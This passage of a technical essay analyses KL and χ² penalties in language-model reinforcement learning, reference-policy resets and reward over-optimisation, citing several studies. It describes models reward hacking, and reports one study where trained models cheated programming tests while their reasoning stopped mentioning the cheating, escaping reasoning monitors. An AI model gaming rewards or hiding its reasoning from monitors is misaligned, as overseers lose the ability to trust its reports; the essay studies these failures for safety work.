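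For KL, divide the possible responses into harmful and harmless ones. The cheapest way to raise the harm rate from q to p is to multiply the probability of every harmful response by p/q and of every harmless one by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Any other way of reaching p also changes the proportions within a group, which adds to the divergence. So

KL ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Setting the right-hand side to 1 nat and solving for p gives a p of about 15.5%, or 1,550 times the reference's rate. When p is 1, the right-hand side is log(1/q), which is 9.21 nats here. A KL divergence of 9.3 nats therefore allows a model that does the harmful thing every time.

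The χ² bound follows from the inequality in the last section. Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Under the reference, this score has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so

p ≤ q + √( χ² · q(1 − q) )

At χ² = 1 this is about 1%.

| Divergence from the reference | Highest harm rate if this is KL (nats) | Highest harm rate if this is χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.11% |
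| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 1.0% |
| 9.21 | 100% | 3.0% |

A KL of 1 nat and a χ² of 1 are different distances from the reference. The policy that reaches 15.5% at a KL of 1 nat has a χ² of about 240. A developer who watches KL may think this policy is close to the reference, while one who limits χ² will notice it.

Training with a KL penalty can produce these worst cases. The exact solution weights each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), so if the reward model scores all the harmful responses higher than the rest by the same amount, training produces exactly the policy that reaches the bound. An advantage of about 7.5β raises the harm rate from 0.01% to 15.5%. With β at 0.1, that is three-quarters of a reward point. If the reward model scores the harmful responses lower than the rest, the same training makes them rarer. The KL figure alone doesn't show whether harmful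 responses became more or less common.

Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. Suppose one training prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request, and the reference complies with one such request in 10,000. A new model that complies with every harmful request and otherwise matches the reference has an average KL of only 0.009 nats. If the training set contains no harmful requests, the average doesn't measure how much the model's responses to them have changed.

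A small average divergence therefore establishes non-inferiority on a rare harm only if it is small enough for the chosen margin. At χ² = 1, the rate in the example rises by at most one percentage point. That satisfies a one-point margin, but such a margin would let the harm become 100 times as common. If the developer is willing to let the rate double, from 0.01% to 0.02%, χ² has to stay below 0.0001 or KL below 0.00004 nats. Few training runs that change a model noticeably could meet either limit, so the developer still has to count harmful responses.

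### Penalties in five tasks

The bounds describe the worst case. To see how penalties work in practice, Laidlaw and colleagues trained new policies with several kinds of penalty on the five tasks where unpenalised training had led to reward hacking. In the chatbot task, the median true reward started at 16.37. It fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty.

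Either penalty prevented the collapse. The advantage of χ² over KL is less certain, because the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs with different random seeds (0.27, against 0.07 for χ²). These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward, whereas a developer with only the proxy would have to guess it.

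In the other four tasks, which involve many steps, the researchers also tried penalising differences in occupancy, meaning how often the new policy and the reference policy reach each situation and take each action there. A penalty on actions instead compares what the two policies would do in each situation that the new policy reaches.

| Task | Base policy | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
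|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In insulin dosing, neither penalty on actions beat the base policy, even at its best strength. A penalty on occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. Results for pandemic policy were similar but less dramatic. In traffic control, penalising actions worked nearly as well as penalising occupancy, so the choice between them matters less there.

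### Agents that act over many steps

In the insulin task, a policy can stay close to the base policy in every action and still go badly wrong. Because less insulin costs less, the trained policy gives slightly smaller doses than the base policy would. Over many doses, the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, which the base policy would seldom have allowed.

A software agent can drift in the same way. Suppose that at each step of a 1,000-step task, the reference has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting something it shouldn't, and a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The KL divergence is about 0.0014 nats per step, which looks negligible, but the chance of at least one such deletion during the task rises from about 10% to 63%. The total divergence over 1,000 steps is 1.4 nats, which would give a developer more reason to worry than the per-step figure.

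Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their result covers any penalty that increases with the average divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, whether the divergence is KL, χ² or another measure of the same family. For every such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy. In their construction, an agent following the base policy occasionally slips from a good state into a bad one that it can't leave. The new policy doubles the chance of slipping. If slips are rare enough, this adds almost nothing to the penalty per step, but the agent spends much more of its time in the bad state.

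For a chatbot that answers once, the action distance and the occupancy distance are identical, which may be why penalising actions works reasonably well there. An agent that browses, edits files and reads the results is more like the insulin task. The occupancy distance cannot be calculated directly, so the researchers train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the distance from its output. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on how good that network is.

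### When the reward has extreme errors

Two theoretical papers from 2024 show how a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is tiny. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, one where the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that the reference produces a response with a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises the average reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.013 nats. Producing rewards above a million once in a million responses gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The extra reward can come entirely from errors in scoring, so the policy may be no better than the reference.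 If the chance of exceeding t shrank like exp(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 nat, however large t was.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Rewards for 16,000 responses sampled from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 reward points, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and they doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice. They concluded that the KL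 penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward removes the heavy tail. Many current rewards are bounded, such as a pass or fail on a test, but bounding doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with another model scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

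A χ² penalty would also have been large in the example above, because producing once-in-a-billion responses one time in 1,000 gives a χ² of about 1,000. This protection fails when the tail is so heavy that the reward has no finite variance, but Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply in that case either.

### When the reference is at fault

A developer may trust the people whose writing a model imitates, but the training penalty measures divergence from the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with the fact that a policy can be close in KL to a second policy, and the second to a third, while the first is far from the third. Suppose a model matches a trusted person except that once in 10,000 times it takes an action the person never would. The divergence of the person from the model is only 0.0001 nats. A new policy that copies the model exactly has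 zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem is that a good imitator has to leave such gaps. They assume an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Each hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. The twin takes only a few more bits to describe, say 20, so it starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) of the original's weight. Since the event has never occurred, both fit the past data equally well.

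When a simple unprecedented event happens, the imitator still assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to reward-maximising behaviour. An agent can then adopt that behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, from then on. This is true however careful the imitated person was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

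The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real language model is, and an agent that can find the reward-maximising plan. As a partial check, the researchers fine-tuned an agent with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral, an open pretrained model. Mixtral tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

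Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't exclude. So far this exists only in theory, because the computation is intractable. A reference with safety training may be a partial remedy, since such training can make known harms much less likely than imitation would. It probably helps less in situations the training didn't cover, which are the ones the theorem is about.

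A reference can also have measurable faults. Korbak and Perez (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This view explains why the penalty is useful. Without the penalty, they argue, maximising reward collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution.

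But staying close to the reference also preserves its mistakes. Suppose the reference complies with 10% of harmful requests and β is 0.5. If the reward model scores compliance one point below refusal, the exact solution reduces the rate to about 1.5%. If it scores the two equally, the rate stays at 10%, so a divergence of zero doesn't show that the policy is safe. Theorem 5.1 bounds only the change from the base policy, so a guaranteed gain over a poor base policy may still leave a poor model. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is nearly optimal, any policy with a guaranteed gain over it is nearly optimal too.

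### Staying where the reward is accurate

The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but distance from the reference policy is only a rough guide to where that is. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token in the responses used to train the reward model, and called a response "supported" if the model's predictions allowed every token in it. The reward model agreed with a larger "gold" reward model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, which is not much better than chance.

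Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point, as long as it produces the kind of text the reward model has seen. In their experiments, the gold reward kept rising at KL distances well beyond the point where it had begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty.

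In effect, this method uses the distribution of the reward model's training data as its reference. That distribution may differ considerably from the anchor when the anchor is a newer checkpoint than the model that produced the data. The method assumes that the reward model is accurate on text similar to its training data. The experiments used a reward model in place of human judges, so they don't show how well the method would work with people's more variable preferences.

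Ackermann and colleagues drop the reference from the objective. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change to the model's parameters changes the reward a lot. An example is odd formatting that makes a judge give a wrong answer full marks. Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the size of the gradient (the rate at which the reward changes with the parameters), which steers training towards flatter regions. They estimate this penalty by calculating the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once at slightly different ones. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 models.

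| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 1.5B (win rate) | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Following instructions, 3B (win rate) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 1.5B (accuracy) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based check, 0.5B (accuracy) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

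The last two rows help explain why some recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty and others have kept it. Training against a judge that the model could fool produced a useful model with the penalty and a ruined one without it, but the penalty mostly hindered training when a program checked the answers.

Gradient regularisation did best in all four rows, but these are small models, and the theory behind it assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. The method doesn't limit how far the model can move from any earlier model, so even the weak guarantees above don't apply, and the developer can rely only on a comparison after training.

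### When staying closer makes things worse

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a stronger penalty for leaving the reference increased reward hacking in a later round of training. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences, using three strengths of the penalty. Each resulting model then became the anchor for a second round of training against a group of small reward models. The researchers added up how far the proxy exceeded true accuracy on mathematics problems during that round. The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

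This is weak evidence. Three results fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. The penalty strength in the second round also depended on the setting used in the first, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The measure divides by each model's starting score, and for the weakest penalty the gap reached −3 million, which suggests that a starting score was close to zero.

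The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty makes responses less varied, but the three models were almost equally varied before the second round, and the paper's own proof implies that a stronger penalty leaves responses more varied. Whether a strong penalty in one round could cause problems in the next is still worth testing, with more settings and repeated runs.

There is better evidence that a KL penalty can make a model's reasoning less likely to reveal cheating. In June 2026, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute reported on models trained on programming problems they solved less than 2% of the time. The researchers described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them, but the models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty. A model called Olmo usually wrote about the cheating in its reasoning before doing it when trained without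 the penalty, but failed to mention it much more often when trained with the penalty. This happened in all three repeated runs. In a single run of a Qwen model, the share of reasoning that didn't match the output rose from about 70% to nearly 100%.

The researchers' leading explanation is that the reference model's reasoning describes honest attempts to solve the problem, so the penalty for diverging from it discourages any mention of cheating. If the model can cheat without reasoning about it first, it loses no reward by leaving out the admission. The penalty made up only 2–3% of the training loss. When the researchers applied it to the final code but not to the reasoning, the mismatch between the two fell by about half.

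These cheats were simple and worked on every problem, and harder ones might force a model to reason openly. It's also unclear how many leading companies use such a penalty. The models that openly described their cheating also behaved badly about three times as often on other tests.

A penalty for diverging from the reference model's reasoning can keep the new model's reasoning similar while its behavior changes. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could then rate the two models as equally honest, even though the new one has learned to cheat.

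## Keeping the training anchor fixed or moving it

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem covers one round of training with one anchor, but a developer who trains a series of models has to choose an anchor for every round. The developer can keep the original supervised model as the anchor for all generations, or replace the anchor with the latest model (a reference reset), either once per generation or every few hundred training steps. The anchor can also be a moving average of recent models or a combination of several models. Some developers use no penalty.

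The anchor is a separate choice from the starting point, the model that training begins with. A developer can start from version 4 and still penalise divergence from version 1. Of the two, only the anchor appears in the exact solution, so the starting point would make no difference if training always reached that solution. Training usually stops short of it, and then the starting point can matter a lot.

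### How cautious steps add up

Call the original model π_0. Training with this model as the anchor gives, in the exact solution,

π_1(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

Now the developer resets the anchor to π_1 and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The new model is π_1 multiplied by exp(r/β), which is π_0 multiplied by exp(2r/β). After K such rounds,

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( K·r(x,y)/β )

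A single run from π_0 with the weaker penalty β/K has exactly this solution. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula in arguing for resets. Every round looks equally cautious because β never changes, but the effective penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks with each round.

Suppose the original model uses some hack in 1% of its responses, the hack earns one more unit of proxy reward than any other response, and β is 1. Each round of training then produces a model whose odds of using the hack are e, or about 2.7, times the anchor's. If the anchor stays fixed at the original model, the odds stay at about 2.7 times the original model's, however many rounds the developer trains.

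| Generation | Hack rate, fixed anchor | Hack rate, anchor reset each time | With resets: KL from the previous model (nats) | With resets: KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.6 |

Each model in the series diverges from its predecessor by at most about 0.12 nats. The ten steps add up to 0.49 nats, yet the tenth model is 4.6 nats from the original. KL divergences can't be added up like distances, as in Cohen and colleagues' argument. A developer who adds up the divergences from ten training logs will underestimate the divergence from the original model, in this case by a factor of about nine. The pattern resembles bio-creep in drug trials, although bio-creep comes from moving the comparator.

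The developer can cancel the effect by raising β in proportion to the number of rounds. With β at 10, the hack rate after ten resets is 2.7%. But this requires knowing the number of rounds in advance, and it gives up the extra freedom that resets are supposed to provide.

### When the reward model changes too

Few developers would use the same reward model for ten generations. If each round has its own reward, the exponents add up:

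π_K(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( [ r_1(x,y) + … + r_K(x,y) ]/β )

An error that every reward model shares accumulates as in the table, but errors that differ from round to round partly cancel. If each new reward model is equally likely to overrate or underrate the hack by one unit, the total error after ten rounds is typically about 3.2 units in either direction, instead of 10. An upward error of that size would still raise the hack rate from 1% to roughly 20%.

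Resets also make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the developer discovers the hack after three rounds, when its rate is 16.9%, and the fourth reward model gives it no advantage. The exact solution for round four returns the rate to 1% with a fixed anchor but leaves it at 16.9% with resets, because the reset anchor now contains the hack. If the fourth reward model instead scores the hack one unit below other responses, the rate falls to 0.4% with the fixed anchor and 6.9% with the reset one. With resets, undoing three bad rounds takes three equally strong corrections.

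The developer also has to check the proxy again under each new anchor. For example, suppose a model can give three kinds of response, with a β of 1 and the same reward model throughout. Bad answers have a true reward and a proxy reward of 0, good answers have 1 for both, and the hack has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 2. The original model gives bad and good answers 49.5% of the time each and uses the hack the remaining 1%.

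| Generation, with resets | Hack rate | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation of the two rewards under this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 11.6% | 1.01 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 27.9% | 1.24 | 0.69 | −0.72 |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.51 | 0.47 | −0.93 |
| 5 | 74.9% | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.98 |

A fixed anchor would hold the model at the first generation's true reward of 0.70. Resetting the anchor once raises the true reward to 0.78, because the proxy is still fairly accurate on the first generation's responses. Further resets lower the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising.

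Whether a model counts as reward hacking again depends on the base policy. Measured against the original model, generations 4 and 5 are reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because their true reward falls below 0.50. But if the developer moves the base policy along with the anchor, no generation meets the definition, even when its true reward is lower than the previous generation's. Generation 3 is worse than generation 2, for example, but it doesn't qualify because the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is already slightly negative under generation 2.

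With small enough steps, this always happens. As the penalty weakens, the true reward changes at a rate proportional to the covariance of the two rewards under the current model, so it can fall only where their correlation is negative. A developer who had people rate a sample of generation 2's responses would therefore see, before the next round of training did any damage, that the reward model had stopped working. The correlation of 0.92 measured on the original model's responses would not show this.

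When the anchor moves, the natural fix is to retrain the reward model on the new anchor's responses. According to Huang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, DeepSeekMath's developers reset the anchor of their mathematics model when they retrained the reward model. Updating both together means that at least the anchor and the reward model's training data come from similar models.

### Why a fixed anchor can lose good answers

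The argument for resets starts from the fact that training algorithms only approximate the exact solution. The exact solution never makes the highest-scoring response less likely, but a real algorithm can. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most reinforcement learning for language models. REINFORCE changes a response's score in proportion to how often the model already produces that response.

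For example, suppose the best response earns a reward of 1 and the model gives it one time in six. A decent response earns 0.9 and appears half the time. The remaining third of the probability is spread thinly over many responses that earn 0. The average reward is about 0.62. The first update raises the decent response's score by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.62), or about 0.14 times the learning rate, but raises the best response's score by only about 0.06 times the learning rate. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the best response is slightly less likely than before, although the average reward has risen.

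Huang and colleagues call the extreme version of this coverage collapse. They measure coverage by how many responses a model needs to generate, on average, to produce one of the best. In Theorem 2.1, they construct a problem in which the original model finds the best response at least one time in six, but REINFORCE drives that probability almost to zero while reward keeps rising. Training then stalls because the model hardly ever produces the best response and so can't learn from it. The number of steps needed to reduce the remaining shortfall in reward to ε grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

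A fixed anchor doesn't prevent the best response from becoming extremely rare during training. The model can get within ε of the highest possible reward only if the penalty for moving away from the anchor is weak, and a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after the best response has already become extremely rare. A strong penalty would protect the best response but keep the model close to where it started. Resetting the anchor between rounds lets the developer use a strong penalty in each round and still make progress over many rounds.

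By Theorem 3.1, if every round comes close enough to its exact solution, the model's reward after T rounds is at most β·log(2C)/T below the highest possible, where C is the original model's coverage. With β at 1, C at 6 and 100 rounds, that gap is at most 0.025. For at least 79% of prompts, every model along the way also produces the best responses at least half as often as the original did.

"Close enough" is a strict condition in this example, where each round would have to end within about 0.00000005 nats of its exact solution. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of responses. They prove that complete algorithms can meet the condition, but only for a simplified model that learns just how to weight fixed features, with a reward that depends linearly on those features. Their only numerical demonstration is a toy problem with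 exact gradients and a reset every 100 steps. It is still unknown how often coverage collapses when real language models are trained.

For a safety claim, the most important assumption is that the reward is correct. The proofs use the same reward to train the model and to judge it. If that reward is a proxy, the theorem's "best response" is the one with the highest proxy reward, which is the hack in the example with three kinds of response. The theorem then guarantees that resets will preserve the model's ability to find the hack and eventually make the hack dominant. Resets are therefore much easier to justify where a program can check the answer than where a reward model estimates what people would prefer.

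### Resets in long training runs

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training ran for 10,400 steps with the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

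The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains that the model can move far from the original reference over thousands of steps, and that the researchers used the resets to balance exploration against stability. It gives the same 400-step interval for a smaller model based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The run contains 26 stretches of 400 steps. If each stretch had reached its exact solution with the same reward, the result would match one run with β at about 0.00004. The stretches almost certainly didn't get that far, and the algorithm also rescales rewards, so 0.00004 isn't an estimate of the effective penalty. But the calculation shows that readers can infer little from a quoted β of 0.001 about divergence from the original model.

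DeepSeek was more careful with rewards that a model could exploit. The second stage of reinforcement learning for the final DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps. The researchers used reward models for people's preferences only in the last 400, because they had found that longer training on those rewards might lead to reward hacking. A graph in the supplement shows the score from a helpfulness reward model rising while performance on programming problems from the site Codeforces falls. Limiting how long the model trains on such a reward doesn't depend on any anchor.

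In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA used resets to keep a small model improving. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They set β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the anchor, to 0.0001. As training went on, the penalty could come to dominate the objective, and the model's updates shrank. They then made a "hard reset", replacing the anchor with a recent snapshot of the model and clearing the optimiser's stored information about past gradients.

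Training took eight successive runs. Near the end of the first, validation scores became unstable and fell. After a hard reset, the second run continued with the same setup and scores improved again. Over the whole process, the researchers report average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

These gains are large, but it's unclear how much the new anchor contributed. Every hard reset also cleared the optimiser's memory, and later runs changed the data, the rewards or the number of responses per problem. The second run is the cleanest test because its settings stayed the same, but its reset still changed both the anchor and the optimiser's memory. Liu and colleagues also tended to reset after a bad validation result, when some recovery was likely anyway. Their validation set included parts of the final evaluation benchmarks, which may have inflated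 the results. They compared only problem-solving scores, so their experiments don't show whether the resets affected safety.

### Restarting from the supervised model

The best evidence for keeping the original model as the anchor comes from a setting with learned rewards. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the training cycle four times, each time collecting preferences, training a reward model and training the policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, so the researchers could compare proxy and true reward throughout.

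In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model judged pairs of answers, and a new reward model learned from those judgements. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with β at 0.0001. The researchers repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

They compared three starting points for the policy:

| Start of each round | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|
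| The original supervised model | Most robust, with the best trade-off between gold reward and KL |
| The latest trained policy | Over-optimised again in round two and didn't recover; average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four |
| A point between the last round's start and its result | Improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting |

Poorer reward data doesn't fully explain the worst result, because policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round with the same way of sampling preference data. The researchers attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety, since a policy that has trained for too long produces a narrow range of answers and has little left to learn from. Mixing the old starting point with the new policy also failed to fix the most over-optimised runs.

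Retraining the reward model greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, at least for policies that restarted each round. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method tested.

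This experiment mainly tests the starting point, although it is often relevant to the choice of anchor. The anchor moved with the starting point because the penalty measured divergence from the policy at the start of each round. Nobody trained a policy that started from the latest model but stayed anchored to the original, which would have separated the two effects. The anchor can also hardly have restrained the policy, because at β = 0.0001 a divergence of 200 nats lowers the reward by only 0.02. With restarting, the final policy had trained for 6,000 steps, compared with 24,000 for the policy that continued from round to round.

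Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that restarting throws away what the policy has learned. With a larger reward model, of 160 million parameters, the mixed starting point did considerably better, and they suggest that it might eventually match restarting. All the models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment supports going back to an earlier checkpoint if the latest policy has learned to exploit the old reward model. The earlier checkpoint is safer because a better reward model may not be enough to repair the latest policy.

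### Moving averages, several anchors and no anchor

A moving average replaces sudden resets with a gradual change. In Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, the anchor's parameters shift slightly towards the model's after every training step:

θ_anchor ← η · θ_anchor + (1 − η) · θ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and η is a number between 0 and 1. The closer η is to 1, the more slowly the anchor moves.

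Their equations show how this differs from a fixed anchor. Suppose the reward keeps pushing the parameters in one direction with constant force. With a fixed anchor, the penalty grows until it balances the push, and the model stops. With a moving average, the model never stops. It settles at a constant speed, which is a fraction of its speed without a penalty:

(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

Using a moving average of the model's parameters as the anchor slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move. Let α be the learning rate, β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the anchor, and η the fraction of the old anchor kept at each update. For a given direction of parameter change, λ measures how strongly the model's responses change. If η is 0.99 and αβλ is 0.01, the model drifts in that direction at half the speed it would without the penalty. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η in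 any direction, training becomes unstable and the gap between the model and its anchor keeps growing.

Zhang and Ba combined the moving average with a more accurate estimate of KL. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for the standard algorithm. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on the HotpotQA test. These results reflect both changes, so they can't be attributed to the anchor alone. The moving average also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was right. That fits Huang and colleagues' claim that a moving anchor helps preserve rare good answers, though it doesn't test their theory directly.

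Another option is to penalise divergence from several anchors at once, each with its own weight. According to *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), in the exact solution, the new model's probability for a response is proportional to the product of the anchors' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, times the usual exp(r/β). If any anchor gives a response zero probability, the new model does too.

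The developer could compromise between holding and moving the anchor by giving the original model a weight of α and the latest model a weight of 1 − α. Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. If the reward stays the same, the exponent in the formula for repeated rounds approaches r/(αβ) instead of growing without limit. Even after endless rounds, the result is no further from the original than one run with a penalty of αβ. In the first example, equal weights would make the hack rate level off at 6.9% instead of approaching 100%. With a weight of only 0.1 on the original model, the rate would eventually reach 99.6%, so that weight has to be substantial to offer much protection.

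Many developers of reasoning models don't use a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that left it out and still did well. Experiments for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also omitted it, suggested that the penalty was unnecessary and that it kept responses from getting longer. But Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements.

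Liu and colleagues argue that leaving out the penalty makes sense mainly for models that haven't yet had supervised training, and that a model that already reasons well benefits from a small penalty. The survey includes a counterexample, in which the Skywork-OR1 team tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. The penalty held the model so close to the reference that its AIME score stopped improving, so the team dropped it. The two findings are compatible if NVIDIA's model benefited because its penalty was very weak and combined with resets, but no one has tested this directly.

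A recipe with no penalty term can still contain an anchor. Huang and colleagues point out that the developers of Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 trained the model so that the log-ratio of the updated model's probabilities to the current model's matched the reward. This keeps each update close to the current model, which changes every round, so the anchor is in effect reset frequently. Other recipes clip updates, which limits how much the training objective can improve by making a response more likely, but clipping need not keep successive models close together.

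### Describing the distance from the original model

Training with a fixed anchor directly measures how far a model has moved from the original supervised model, at least on the training prompts. A developer can report this distance to customers or a regulator, but can't work it out from β alone. If training ends with a higher penalised objective than it began with, the divergence is at most the gain in proxy reward divided by β. With a gain of 1 and a β of 0.001, that limit is 1,000 nats, which is enough for almost any change in behaviour.

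| Anchor | What the training record supports |
|---|---|
| Original model throughout | "The new model's average divergence from the original was D nats on the training prompts." |
| Reset every generation or every few hundred steps | "Each model's average divergence from the anchor before it was D nats." The total could be far more than the sum. |
| Moving average | "The model stayed within D nats of an average of its recent versions." This limits the speed of change, not the total. |
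| Original model with weight α, plus others | "The average divergence from the original was at most D/α nats," where D is the weighted total. |
| None | Nothing about distance from the original |

The developer can fill the gaps by separately measuring the final model's KL divergence from the original on a set of prompts. This works with any anchor or none, and in the ten-generation example it would show the 4.6 nats that were not visible in the individual steps. The measurement takes little compute compared with training, but the developer has to keep a copy of the original model and choose prompts that cover the kinds of request the claim is about.

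## Deciding how much loss to allow

A developer who has chosen a comparator still has to decide how much worse the new model may be. Drug regulators use two limits for this. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect compared with placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. A new drug that loses less than M1 still has some effect, but it must lose less than M2 to pass. M2 can't be larger than M1, because a drug with no effect could then pass.

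The FDA illustrates both limits with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In past trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The 95% interval for that effect started at 2.1 points, and this cautious figure became M1. Doctors would accept losing no more than half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and the drug reached the market.

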